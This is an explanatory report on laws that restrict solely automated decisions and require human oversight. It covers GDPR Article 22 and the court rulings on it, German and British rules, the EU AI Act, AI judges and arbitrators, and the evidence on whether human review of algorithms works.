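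A right to override software also does little good if employers discourage workers from exercising it. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases each had handled. An early version of a California bill on critical infrastructure would have banned performance measures that pressure workers to accept a model's recommendations, but the bill no longer contained that language by the time Khan wrote.

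## Solely automated decisions in European law

California's employment act does not define "solely", but European courts have already had to interpret the word. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, an organisation generally may not let software alone make an important decision about someone. A *solely automated decision* is one that an organisation makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 applies to lenders, employers and government offices, while the American laws each cover one kind of decision.

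### From France's 1978 law to the GDPR

The rule began in France. In 1974 Le Monde exposed SAFARI, a plan to link the government's files on each citizen through a single identity number, and the outcry led ministers to set up a commission on computing and civil liberties. A data law followed in January 1978. Its second article barred officials and companies from making decisions that assessed someone's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile. Judges could not base such a decision on a profile at all. Under the first article, computing must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. Concern for human identity is a non-outcome justification, since making profiles more accurate would not resolve it.

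The European Commission took up the French rule in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive and gave its own reason, that people lose the ability to influence decisions about them when a powerful institution relies only on their "data shadow". In its revised proposal of 1992, it added that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a program's "apparently objective and incontrovertible" output and abdicate responsibility. This second concern is a good reason for a different rule, because a ban on decisions without a human does not stop a manager from always deferring to the software.

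Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate traits such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. It made an exception for contracts if the software granted the person's request. A lender could therefore approve loans automatically but needed safeguards to refuse them automatically. Washington now treats health insurers similarly.

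The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 and dropped this distinction between approvals and refusals. It introduced fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under its preamble, organisations that automate decisions should use sound statistical methods, correct errors and prevent discrimination. These are outcome justifications, which better software could satisfy. But the regulation kept the older idea that people should be able to take part in decisions about themselves, and gives them a right to state their point of view.

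### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 applies only when an organisation makes a decision solely by automated means and the decision has a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone. Cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application has a similarly significant effect, according to the preamble. Most targeted advertising does not meet this threshold, but European regulators think repeatedly showing advertisements for expensive loans to someone in financial trouble could.

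The meaning of "solely" is harder to settle. If any human involvement were enough, an organisation could avoid the rule by having someone press a button. The regulators therefore required, in their 2018 guidelines, meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the review little more than symbolic, so the deactivations counted as solely automated. On that reasoning, the denials that Cigna's doctors signed in batches would have been solely automated too.

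There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

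In its first judgment on Article 22, in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the article is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The article is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, which could mean that an organisation may automate freely until somebody objects, but the Court rejected that reading.

### A refused loan and the SCHUFA judgment

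Suppose a nurse in Frankfurt applies online for a €5,000 loan to replace her car. The lender's software retrieves her score from a credit agency. Her score is 62 out of 100, and the software rejects everyone below 80, so she is refused within seconds. This is clearly a solely automated decision, and the preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The lender will probably rely on the contract exception, so it has to show that automation was necessary. Regulators don't consider automation necessary if an equally effective and less intrusive method exists. They accept that a lender handling tens of thousands of applications may have no practical alternative, but a small lender could struggle to explain why an employee could not have read the nurse's application. Even if the exception applies, she can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. She might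 then point out that the agency has confused her with a debtor of the same name.

Suppose the lender employs a clerk who sees each score and confirms the refusal. The lender can argue that a human made the decision, and the agency can argue that it only supplied a number. If both are right, Article 22 applies to neither of them.

The Court of Justice closed this gap in the 2023 judgment. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after a poor assessment from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When OQ asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The German court hearing the case found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding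 whether to contract with someone. The judges reasoned that applicants would otherwise lose their protection, because the agency would owe them no safeguards and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The exceptions to Article 22 suit lenders better than credit agencies. SCHUFA has no loan contract with the nurse and usually has not asked for her explicit consent, so it needs a law that authorises scoring. The judges seriously doubted that the existing German provision was compatible with EU law, but left the question to the German court. The ruling does not specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score for Article 22 to cover the agency. If the nurse's lender gave equal weight to her income, her job and her score, the agency might fall outside the article even if a better score would have won her the loan.

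A later ruling made the nurse's right to an explanation more useful. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. With that kind of explanation, the nurse might learn that she could reach a score of 80 just by closing two unused credit cards.

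### Decisions before the last step

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021), published before the SCHUFA judgment, argued that Article 22 fits badly with the way organisations use software. The provision is written for one decision made at one moment, whereas many systems sort people in several stages. If it is applied only to the last stage, human involvement there can exempt the whole process.

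Suppose a council's software ranks 300 families for a vacant flat and shows an officer the top five. The officer interviews all five and chooses carefully. The council can truthfully say that a person made the final choice, but the software had already excluded the other 295 families. Binns and Veale also described selective automation, in which people review most cases but software decides the rest. If an organisation describes only its process as a whole, human involvement may seem adequate even though no person reviewed some of the cases.

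The SCHUFA judgment answers part of this criticism by treating the score itself as the decision. By the same logic, the family ranked sixth could argue that the ranking was the decision. But somebody still has to show how heavily the final decision-maker relied on the score or ranking, and the organisation holds that evidence.

An organisation can easily dispute whether a decision was solely automated, as happened with England's school grades in 2020. Exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so the regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers predicted, and lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades. Ofqual maintained that this involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff took part. The government abandoned the model within days, after students protested, so no court had to rule on that claim.

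A newer EU rule on consumer credit avoids the problem by leaving out the word "solely". Under a 2023 directive that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer may demand human intervention whenever an assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing. The nurse can ask the lender for an explanation and a review even if a conscientious clerk made the decision. This right is easier to enforce than Article 22 because she does not have to find out what the clerk did. However, the rule does not forbid automation, and the reviewer may be a colleague of the clerk who sees the same score.

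### Automated decisions by German authorities

Article 22 of the GDPR lets member states authorise automated decisions by law. Germany has done so for its public authorities. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Germany, section 35a | Britain, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Public bodies and private organisations | Administrative acts by public authorities | Public bodies and private organisations |
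| Software may decide alone | If contract, law or explicit consent provides an exception | If a law permits it and the authority has no discretion | In most cases, unless the decision uses sensitive data |
| Main limit | The reason for automating | The kind of legal judgement involved | The safeguards afterwards |

Under Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, which has applied since January 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated administrative act only if another legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". The latter is the limited freedom that some officials have to judge matters such as a candidate's exam performance. Legislators must authorize automation separately for each field, so they have to consider whether automation suits it.

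For example, if students whose parents earn less than a fixed amount are entitled to a grant of a fixed size, software could award the grant, because the law leaves only one correct answer. Software could not decide whether to waive repayment for a student who dropped out if the authority "may" do so in cases of hardship. The parliamentary committee that added section 35a to a tax bill reasoned that discretion requires a person to assess the individual case. Finland draws a similar line, and its authorities must determine in advance which types of decision require case-by-case discretion.

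This arrangement has two advantages. Elected legislators choose what to automate, and a citizen or a court can check a decision that has one correct answer. German tax law adds a safeguard. The tax office may assess returns automatically, but if a taxpayer writes an explanation in a designated field, the case goes to an official. People with unusual circumstances can have a human consider their case before the decision, without having to win an appeal.

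However, automating a decision can be unsafe even when the decision involves no discretion. From 2015 Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment. The calculation involved no discretion, but it was unlawful, and the government pursued more than 400,000 people for debts based on it. German legislators could authorise a similarly faulty calculation and still comply with section 35a.

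The discretion test also does not depend on how much is at stake. Software could issue a tax bill for €50,000 but could not waive a €20 fee if the law left the waiver to an official's discretion. The test may also permit software to make some decisions that call for judgement. German courts treat most vague legal terms, such as "unreliable" when applied to a trader, as having one correct meaning that judges can review in full. On that view, the authority has no margin of assessment, so legislators could allow software to apply the term.

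When the Bundestag passed section 35a in 2016, software was poor at weighing individual circumstances, so discretion was a convenient marker of decisions it could not make. Language models can now read a student's letter about hardship and compare it with earlier cases. If the limit on automating discretionary decisions rested only on accuracy, legislators would have a growing reason to relax it. The limit is easier to defend on grounds of democratic authority, because when a statute provides that an official "may" waive a debt, it gives the choice to someone who answers to a minister.

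### Britain's reform

Britain's government considered abolishing Article 22 after a task force of three Conservative MPs recommended it in 2021. The task force thought the article discouraged useful automation, and pointed out that decisions with human review can also be wrong or biased. Most respondents to the government's consultation opposed abolition, so ministers proposed relaxing the rule instead. Parliament relaxed it under a Labour government in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the change took effect in February 2026.

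An organisation in Britain no longer needs a contract, a specific law or consent to make a significant decision by software alone. It still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using the data, such as a legitimate business interest. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts into statute what European regulators had said in guidelines.

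The nurse would notice little difference if she lived in Leeds, because a lender in Frankfurt that relies on the contract exception owes her almost the same safeguards. The reform matters more when no contract is involved. For example, a company that keeps a list of suspected fraudsters has no contract with the people on it and could not realistically ask for their consent. In the EU it would need a law authorising automated listing, whereas in Britain it can generally let software add names if it offers the safeguards.

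The best argument for the British approach is that the exceptions in Article 22 do not depend on the risk to the person. Consent gives little protection to someone who needs a loan when every lender offers the same terms, and a contract does not make software more accurate. The safeguards, by contrast, address the decision itself. The European Commission seems to have accepted the change, since in December 2025 it renewed its ruling that British law protects personal data adequately.

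Opponents argue that safeguards after a decision help only those who use them. Few American patients appeal when an insurer refuses to pay, and there is little reason to expect people on a fraud list to appeal more often. Under a prohibition, the organisation has to justify automation before it affects anyone. Civil liberties groups also objected to a power that lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. Although a minister could use this power to require careful review, a future one could declare that a brief look at a score is enough.

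### The proposal to reword Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own relaxation in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Article 22 would begin by stating that an organisation may make a solely automated decision only in the three existing situations, rather than by setting out a right. The proposal would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

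EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The first change is smaller than this suggests, because forbidding something except in three situations is logically the same as allowing it only in those situations, although judges may interpret exceptions to a right more narrowly. The second change, to the necessity test, matters more because the nurse could no longer argue that the lender should have used a clerk. EDRi warned that this change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

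The member states accepted the second change more readily than the first. The Council of the EU, where their governments negotiate, restored the original structure in its early drafts, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). According to the Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the compromise preserved "the prohibition with limited exemptions". But the compromise also contained a recital, an explanatory clause in the preamble, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

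The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also kept the Commission's proposed limit that an organisation should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. A lender would then have to compare programs with each other, but not with an employee. This would give the lender more legal certainty, and a borrower who cares mainly about privacy may be no worse off. But the word "necessary" would no longer help keep humans involved.

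Governments could not agree on the whole package in June. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that ambassadors took it off their agenda and left it to Ireland, which was about to take over the Council's presidency. The governments reached a common position on 21 October, the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), which deals mainly with cookies and the use of personal data to train AI, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

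The law has not changed yet. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations between the institutions can start only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Parliament may resist weakening Article 22. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft by two parliamentary committees that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft.

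### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes another approach. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring and many public benefits. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
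- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should have noticed that it was wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it does not ban autonomous performance. The nurse's lender might satisfy it by having an employee who watches refusal rates, investigates odd patterns and can switch the system off. Each refusal would still be solely automated, so the lender would need an exception under Article 22. If clerks properly considered every application, Article 22 would not apply to the lender's decisions, but Article 14 would still apply to the software that advised the clerks.

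The two articles also place duties on different parties. Article 22 binds the organisation that makes the decision. Article 14 mainly binds the developer. Another article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This division is sensible, because a lender cannot add an override to software that the developer built without one. But a developer that provides every control listed in Article 14 may still have no influence over whether the lender gives its staff time to use them.

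The act does require people to check individual outputs when AI is used to identify someone remotely from a face or other biometric data. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their errors are independent, only one false match in a hundred will get past both. But if the second checker sees the same blurred image and knows what the first one decided, the two will often make the same mistake, and the figure could be much closer to one in ten. Requiring two confirmations also means losing more correct matches. If each checker independently rejects one correct match in twenty, together they will lose almost one in ten.

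The rule has a large exception, because national or EU law can remove the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation. A second check can be hard to arrange when officers are looking for an armed suspect in a crowd, but there is time for one when an asylum file takes months to process.

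Chiodo, Müller and colleagues argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) that both Article 22 and Article 14 take too simple a view of human involvement. They distinguish three arrangements by what the person can contribute. In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only stop the machine or let it continue. In *endpoint action*, the machine does part of the task and hands the rest to the person, who produces the final answer. In *involved interaction*, the machine and the person pass the problem back and forth, so the person's answers affect later steps.

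A clerk who can only confirm or block the software's refusal of the nurse's loan is doing trivial monitoring. In endpoint action, the clerk could choose between several loan offers prepared by the software. In involved interaction, the clerk might notice that the score reflected somebody else's debt, correct the record and have the software calculate again. Chiodo and colleagues think this third arrangement has the most potential for safety and makes the result easier to explain. But they find that it makes responsibility harder to assign, because the final answer depends on many small contributions from each side. They argue from the theory of computation and did not test whether clerks catch more mistakes this way. Their argument exposes a weakness in the word "solely", because human involvement may include both a clerk who can only say yes or no and one who can reopen the whole calculation.

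Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act to postpone it. The Commission argued that companies could not prepare without technical standards, which were late. Parliament and the Council adopted their negotiating positions in March 2026 and then reached an agreement, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported that month. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the act lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

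The delay may have a lasting effect because the act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless developers later change their design significantly. Public authorities must still make their systems comply eventually. But a lender that buys a scoring system in 2027 and doesn't change its design could use it for years without the controls that Article 14 requires. Applicants like the nurse could still rely on Article 22 and the consumer credit rules, which apply regardless of when the lender bought its software.

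## Judges and arbitrators

Under the EU's AI Act, software that helps judges research and apply the law is classed as high-risk. The Act's preamble allows AI to support judges but not to replace them, and makes no exception for software that decides cases as well as they do. If software ever reaches that standard, the rule will need a justification other than accuracy.

### Where the law requires a person

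The US Constitution does not state that judges must be human, but it gives federal judges a salary that Congress cannot reduce and requires them to take an oath. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, infers from these provisions that a federal judge must be a person. On that reading, replacing federal judges with software would require a constitutional amendment, except perhaps in some courts that Congress created under its other powers.

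Secure pay and tenure let judges rule against the government without fearing for their jobs. An AI court would need guarantees of independence for whoever controls its software. Otherwise, the government could threaten the jobs of the people who maintain it, or order an update before an important case to influence the ruling.

California's constitution is more explicit. It lets the parties to a lawsuit agree to a temporary judge but requires that judge to be a sworn member of the State Bar, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 924* (2023). Software therefore could not try a case in a California court even if both parties wanted it to.

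Parties would have more freedom to use AI in arbitration, where they choose a private decision-maker and courts normally enforce the award without re-examining its merits. France limits this freedom. Under Article 1450 of its code of civil procedure, only a natural person with full civil rights may act as arbitrator in a domestic case. If the parties name an organisation, it may only administer the arbitration. The drafters wanted to exclude organisations, but the wording also excludes software. Since 2019 France has also barred online arbitration services from relying solely on automated processing of personal data.

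### California's 2026 law

On 30 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed a law on generative AI in legal work. Under the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), attorneys may use generative AI as an aid but may not delegate the practice of law to it. They must keep confidential information out of systems that outsiders can access, take reasonable steps to verify the output, and tell the court when they have used AI in a document they submit. A responsible attorney must personally verify every citation in a filing.

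The rule on citations addresses a well-documented problem. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes a California brief in which ChatGPT invented 21 of the 23 quotations, and cites a researcher's list of 1,641 legal decisions involving material that AI made up. A person can properly do a task as narrow as looking up a case. A program connected to a legal database could do it too, perhaps more reliably, but the word "personally" in the rule excludes that option.

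The law demands less of judges than of lawyers, who must disclose using AI on a motion. An earlier version would have made judges disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI in preparing a ruling. The final law only requires the Judicial Council, which sets rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard, under which judges should consider disclosure. Judges may therefore use AI on a ruling without telling anyone, and the Los Angeles County court is already testing an AI clerk.

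The law has two main rules for arbitrators. They may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, and they may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, opposed the bill. The AAA had launched an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses, according to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

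The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a system in which software drafts the award and a human arbitrator issues it. Both parties must opt in. They submit their claims and evidence, then check the software's summary of them. The software analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record. The arbitrator, who is trained for the purpose, then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and takes responsibility for any errors.

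The parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or signed it after a glance. Cigna's patients had the same problem with their denial letters. The association could reassure parties by publishing how often its arbitrators change the draft's result.

In early testing, the association found that the system resolved disputes 20 to 25 per cent faster and cut costs by at least 35 per cent. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* reports a more optimistic estimate from the association, a fall in resolution time from 60–75 days to 30–45 days. These figures don't measure whether the awards are correct.

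Arbitrators in California may no longer be allowed to use the system. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an early draft of the bill would prohibit it. Legislators later removed several detailed restrictions, including a ban on using AI to replace an arbitrator's independent analysis, but kept the ban on delegating any part of the decision. Software that weighs evidence and applies the law seems to make part of the decision. The association can reply that a draft award decides nothing until a person adopts it. A court may have to settle this if a losing party asks it to set aside an award.

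Two features of the law fit badly with its purpose. It makes no exception when both parties asked for the software. It also applies only to arbitrators who delegate, so two firms that appointed a program and no human arbitrator would not clearly break it, though a court might refuse to treat the result as an arbitration. Summaries in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that legislators also dropped a clause making arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award.

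### If the opinions persuade

Whether the law should require a person to decide may depend on the kind of decision. Suppose a builder claims $18,000 from a restaurant owner for a new kitchen. The owner says the tiling is defective, and both agree to let software decide from the invoices and photographs. Now suppose a court must sentence a 19-year-old who has pleaded guilty to burglary, for which the law allows anything from probation to four years in prison.

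Volokh would in principle let software decide both cases if it passed the right test. The argument has four premises:

1. What matters is the quality of a judge's output, whatever process produces it.
2. We should compare software with the average person who would otherwise do the job, since human judges make mistakes too.
3. People disagree about which legal answers are correct, so the best measure is whether an opinion persuades expert evaluators who do not know who wrote it.
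4. Once someone's work is reliably good enough, we stop checking every piece of it, as a law firm does when it promotes an associate to partner.

Volokh concludes that we should accept an AI judge if its opinions persuade a panel, perhaps of retired judges, at least as often as human judges' opinions do. The software could write the strongest opinion for each possible result, then choose the one most likely to persuade. Its fact-finding would need a separate test, using recorded testimony from cases where the testers know who told the truth.

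AI arbitration works well for the kitchen dispute. Volokh sees arbitration as a place to try out AI judging because nobody has to accept it, and he suggests that business and consumer groups could agree on a set of test cases in advance. If the software passes, the builder and the owner get a cheap, quick decision of ordinary quality. The case for using it depends heavily on their agreement, and would be weaker if the builder had put a clause requiring the software in the small print of a contract that the homeowner never read.

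The third premise is the most doubtful. An evaluator who reads only the finished opinion may not notice that it omits an awkward precedent, and a program that picks whatever persuades best could come to select opinions with such omissions. Volokh relies on retired judges' long experience of resisting clever advocates. It would be safer to give the judges the full record and the best opinion for the other side as well.

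In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects to the first premise. Even if software accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, the prediction would come from correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. Volokh answers that human judges often can't say why they believed a witness either, and find their reasons afterwards. That is a fair answer for a routine dispute over tiles, but it is less reassuring when a case is unlike any the software has processed, because a record of success based on past patterns is then weaker evidence that it will decide well.

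Evaluators would also disagree with each other about the burglar's sentence. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy and colleagues (1981) asked 208 federal judges to sentence the defendants in 16 hypothetical cases. The judges agreed unanimously on a prison term in only three. If a panel is that divided, persuading most of its members would not show that the burglar deserves two years instead of three. But the same disagreement also weakens the case for human judges, because whether the burglar goes free may depend on which judge he gets, while software could at least treat identical cases the same way.

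### A judge who could be the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judges on grounds that do not depend on better outcomes. Their first premise is that in a democracy those who judge others should be vulnerable to the same process and its effects. Unlike a program, a human judge could one day be a defendant under the same law. They conclude that some judgments should stay with people, even if machines become better by every practical measure.

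The argument has little force in the kitchen dispute, where the builder and the owner chose the software themselves and neither faces punishment by the state. It has much more force in the burglar's case, because the state will imprison him whether he agrees or not.

One objection is that the reversal is mostly theoretical, since a judge with a secure salary is very unlikely to be tried for burglary. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises a deeper objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, which is that role reversal serves further ends that we might achieve in other ways under AI judges. If the aim is to restrain harsh punishment, for example, it may be enough that the legislators who set the software's rules must live under them. But if the aim is that only a fellow citizen should decide to take away a citizen's liberty, the judge must be a citizen.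 Testing the software could not settle whether that is worth having if it also means less consistent sentences, because that is a moral question.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect the idea to mercy in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They argue that role reversal makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. Since software could hand down a lenient sentence, their claim must be that leniency counts as mercy only when it comes from someone who could have been in the defendant's place.

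In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. The model is now old, and a developer could instruct a newer one to take sympathy into account. It is also unclear that the judges did better, since sympathy may lead a judge to give a shorter sentence to a burglar who expresses remorse well than to one who is equally sorry but inarticulate.

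### A right to better software

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asks whether people should have a general right to have a human make the state's decisions about them, of the kind that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to promise. Huq considers four possible grounds for it:

- Human decisions might be more accurate overall.
- People have an interest in taking part in the decision and offering reasons.
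- Machines might fail to consider the individual or to give reasoned judgments.
- Automation might have harmful effects on society, such as shifting power.

Huq finds that none of these arguments supports a general right to a human decision. Machines can be more accurate than people and can improve, and people's reasoning is also hidden from others. Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 people given a 30 per cent chance of reoffending do reoffend. Huq's right is broader and includes due process, privacy and equality.

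Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* explains why letting individuals appeal to a human may not help. Suppose software marks 1,000 exams and gets 50 grades wrong. Ten students with grades that are too low appeal, and so do 100 whose low grades were correct. If the reviewers fix all ten but also raise 20 of the correct grades, 60 grades are now wrong. This is a good reason to examine the whole system as well as individual complaints, but a poor reason to deny anyone an appeal. An appeal is especially important for a prisoner whose sentence is a year too long because the software counted someone else's conviction, since correct sentences for everyone else do not make up for his extra year.

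Huq accepts that machines should not decide where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the decision calls for moral judgement. Software might therefore estimate how likely the burglar is to reoffend, but it should not decide how much punishment he deserves, because that is a moral judgement. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *State v. Loomis*, holding that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Huq's argument is about the state, so it does not directly cover the kitchen dispute, but the builder and the owner would be wise to ask for the same evidence of calibration.

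### How automation could change justice

All these arguments judge people and machines by a fixed idea of a good decision. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, warn that AI may change that idea. They distinguish *equitable justice*, which relies on discretionary moral judgement, from *codified justice*, which applies standard rules uniformly. AI is better suited to codified justice. They expect courts to use AI more because it is efficient and at least looks impartial, and the public to come to value what it does well. Legislators may then rewrite the law to suit AI. For instance, some definitions of murder require a "malignant heart", and a legislature might replace that moral test with facts that software can measure.

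If they are right, evaluators who had spent years reading AI opinions might find them persuasive because their own standards had changed, which would make Volokh's test easier to pass for a bad reason. Solove and Matsumi (2024) make the related point that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision.

A legal system can drift towards codified justice without AI. In 1987 the United States introduced federal sentencing guidelines that set the range for each sentence from a grid of offence levels and criminal histories. Judges had to follow them until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. A legal system can therefore turn back, but this might be harder if it no longer employed judges with experience of using discretion.

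Some lawyers would welcome the change. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) argues that textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a statute rather than their own sense of justice, have to favour AI judges once AI interprets texts better than people do. Kieffaber imagines a country where elected legislators write the laws and a language model applies them and can also give opinions in advance. Our builder could then have asked whether the tiles met the contract before laying them. This would help in commerce, where people plan around the rules. In sentencing, legislators would have to foresee every circumstance that ought to matter, and judges have discretion largely because legislators can't do that.

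### What people consider fair

People are more likely to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair, so courts have a practical reason to care what the public thinks of AI judges. Lat discusses a "human-AI fairness gap" in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia investigated this gap in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2023) by having several thousand Americans read about a legal case and rate how fair the proceedings were. The descriptions varied in whether the judge was a person or an AI, whether the judge held a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision.

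Participants rated human judges as fairer, other things being equal. But a hearing and an understandable decision raised the ratings of AI judges, in some comparisons enough to match a human judge who offered neither. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that it could not understand the litigant. Better software and good evidence could reduce these doubts about outcomes.

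*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2023) reports two experiments with 1,822 participants and a pooled analysis of data on 3,039 people. Participants recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human was judging. They trusted the algorithm especially little in emotionally complex cases, compared with simple or technical ones. The kitchen dispute is technical, while the burglar's sentence is likely to be emotional for him, his family and the people he robbed.

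People in both studies were imagining a case, with no money or freedom at stake, and had no experience of AI judges. The choices litigants make in real disputes are better evidence. Bridget McCormack, the AAA's chief executive and a former chief justice of Michigan, has reported a large number of requests for its AI arbitrator. But she has an interest in promoting it, and her customers know that a person will sign the award. She also thinks courts should always keep humans in the loop.

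## Whether required human oversight works

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator drafts an award, and a person reads and signs it. Many other requirements for human involvement work similarly. They let software do most of the work because legislators expect a reviewer to notice its errors. This justification depends on outcomes, so experiments can test it.

### Green's survey of policies

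Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on how officials should oversee the algorithms that governments use. More than half were laws or bills. Others were official guidance, and ten concerned risk scores that American courts and a child protection agency use. Green sorted the documents by what they ask for:

- Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as the GDPR does.
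- Fourteen insist that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software's advice.
- Seven require "meaningful" human input, which usually means that the official can overrule the software, understands it and weighs all the relevant information.

Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover most of the controversial systems, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision. An agency can also avoid the restrictions by having someone approve every output. Letting people override an algorithm does not guarantee better decisions either. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London believed a live facial recognition system's matches were right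 about three times as often as they were. Explanations of an algorithm's output are supposed to make review meaningful, but they can also increase people's trust in its wrong answers.

The evidence about judges is harder to interpret than the evidence about the police. A judge who detains someone against the software's advice may know something the score leaves out, and nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. There is also some evidence that oversight can work. Green cites a study of child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

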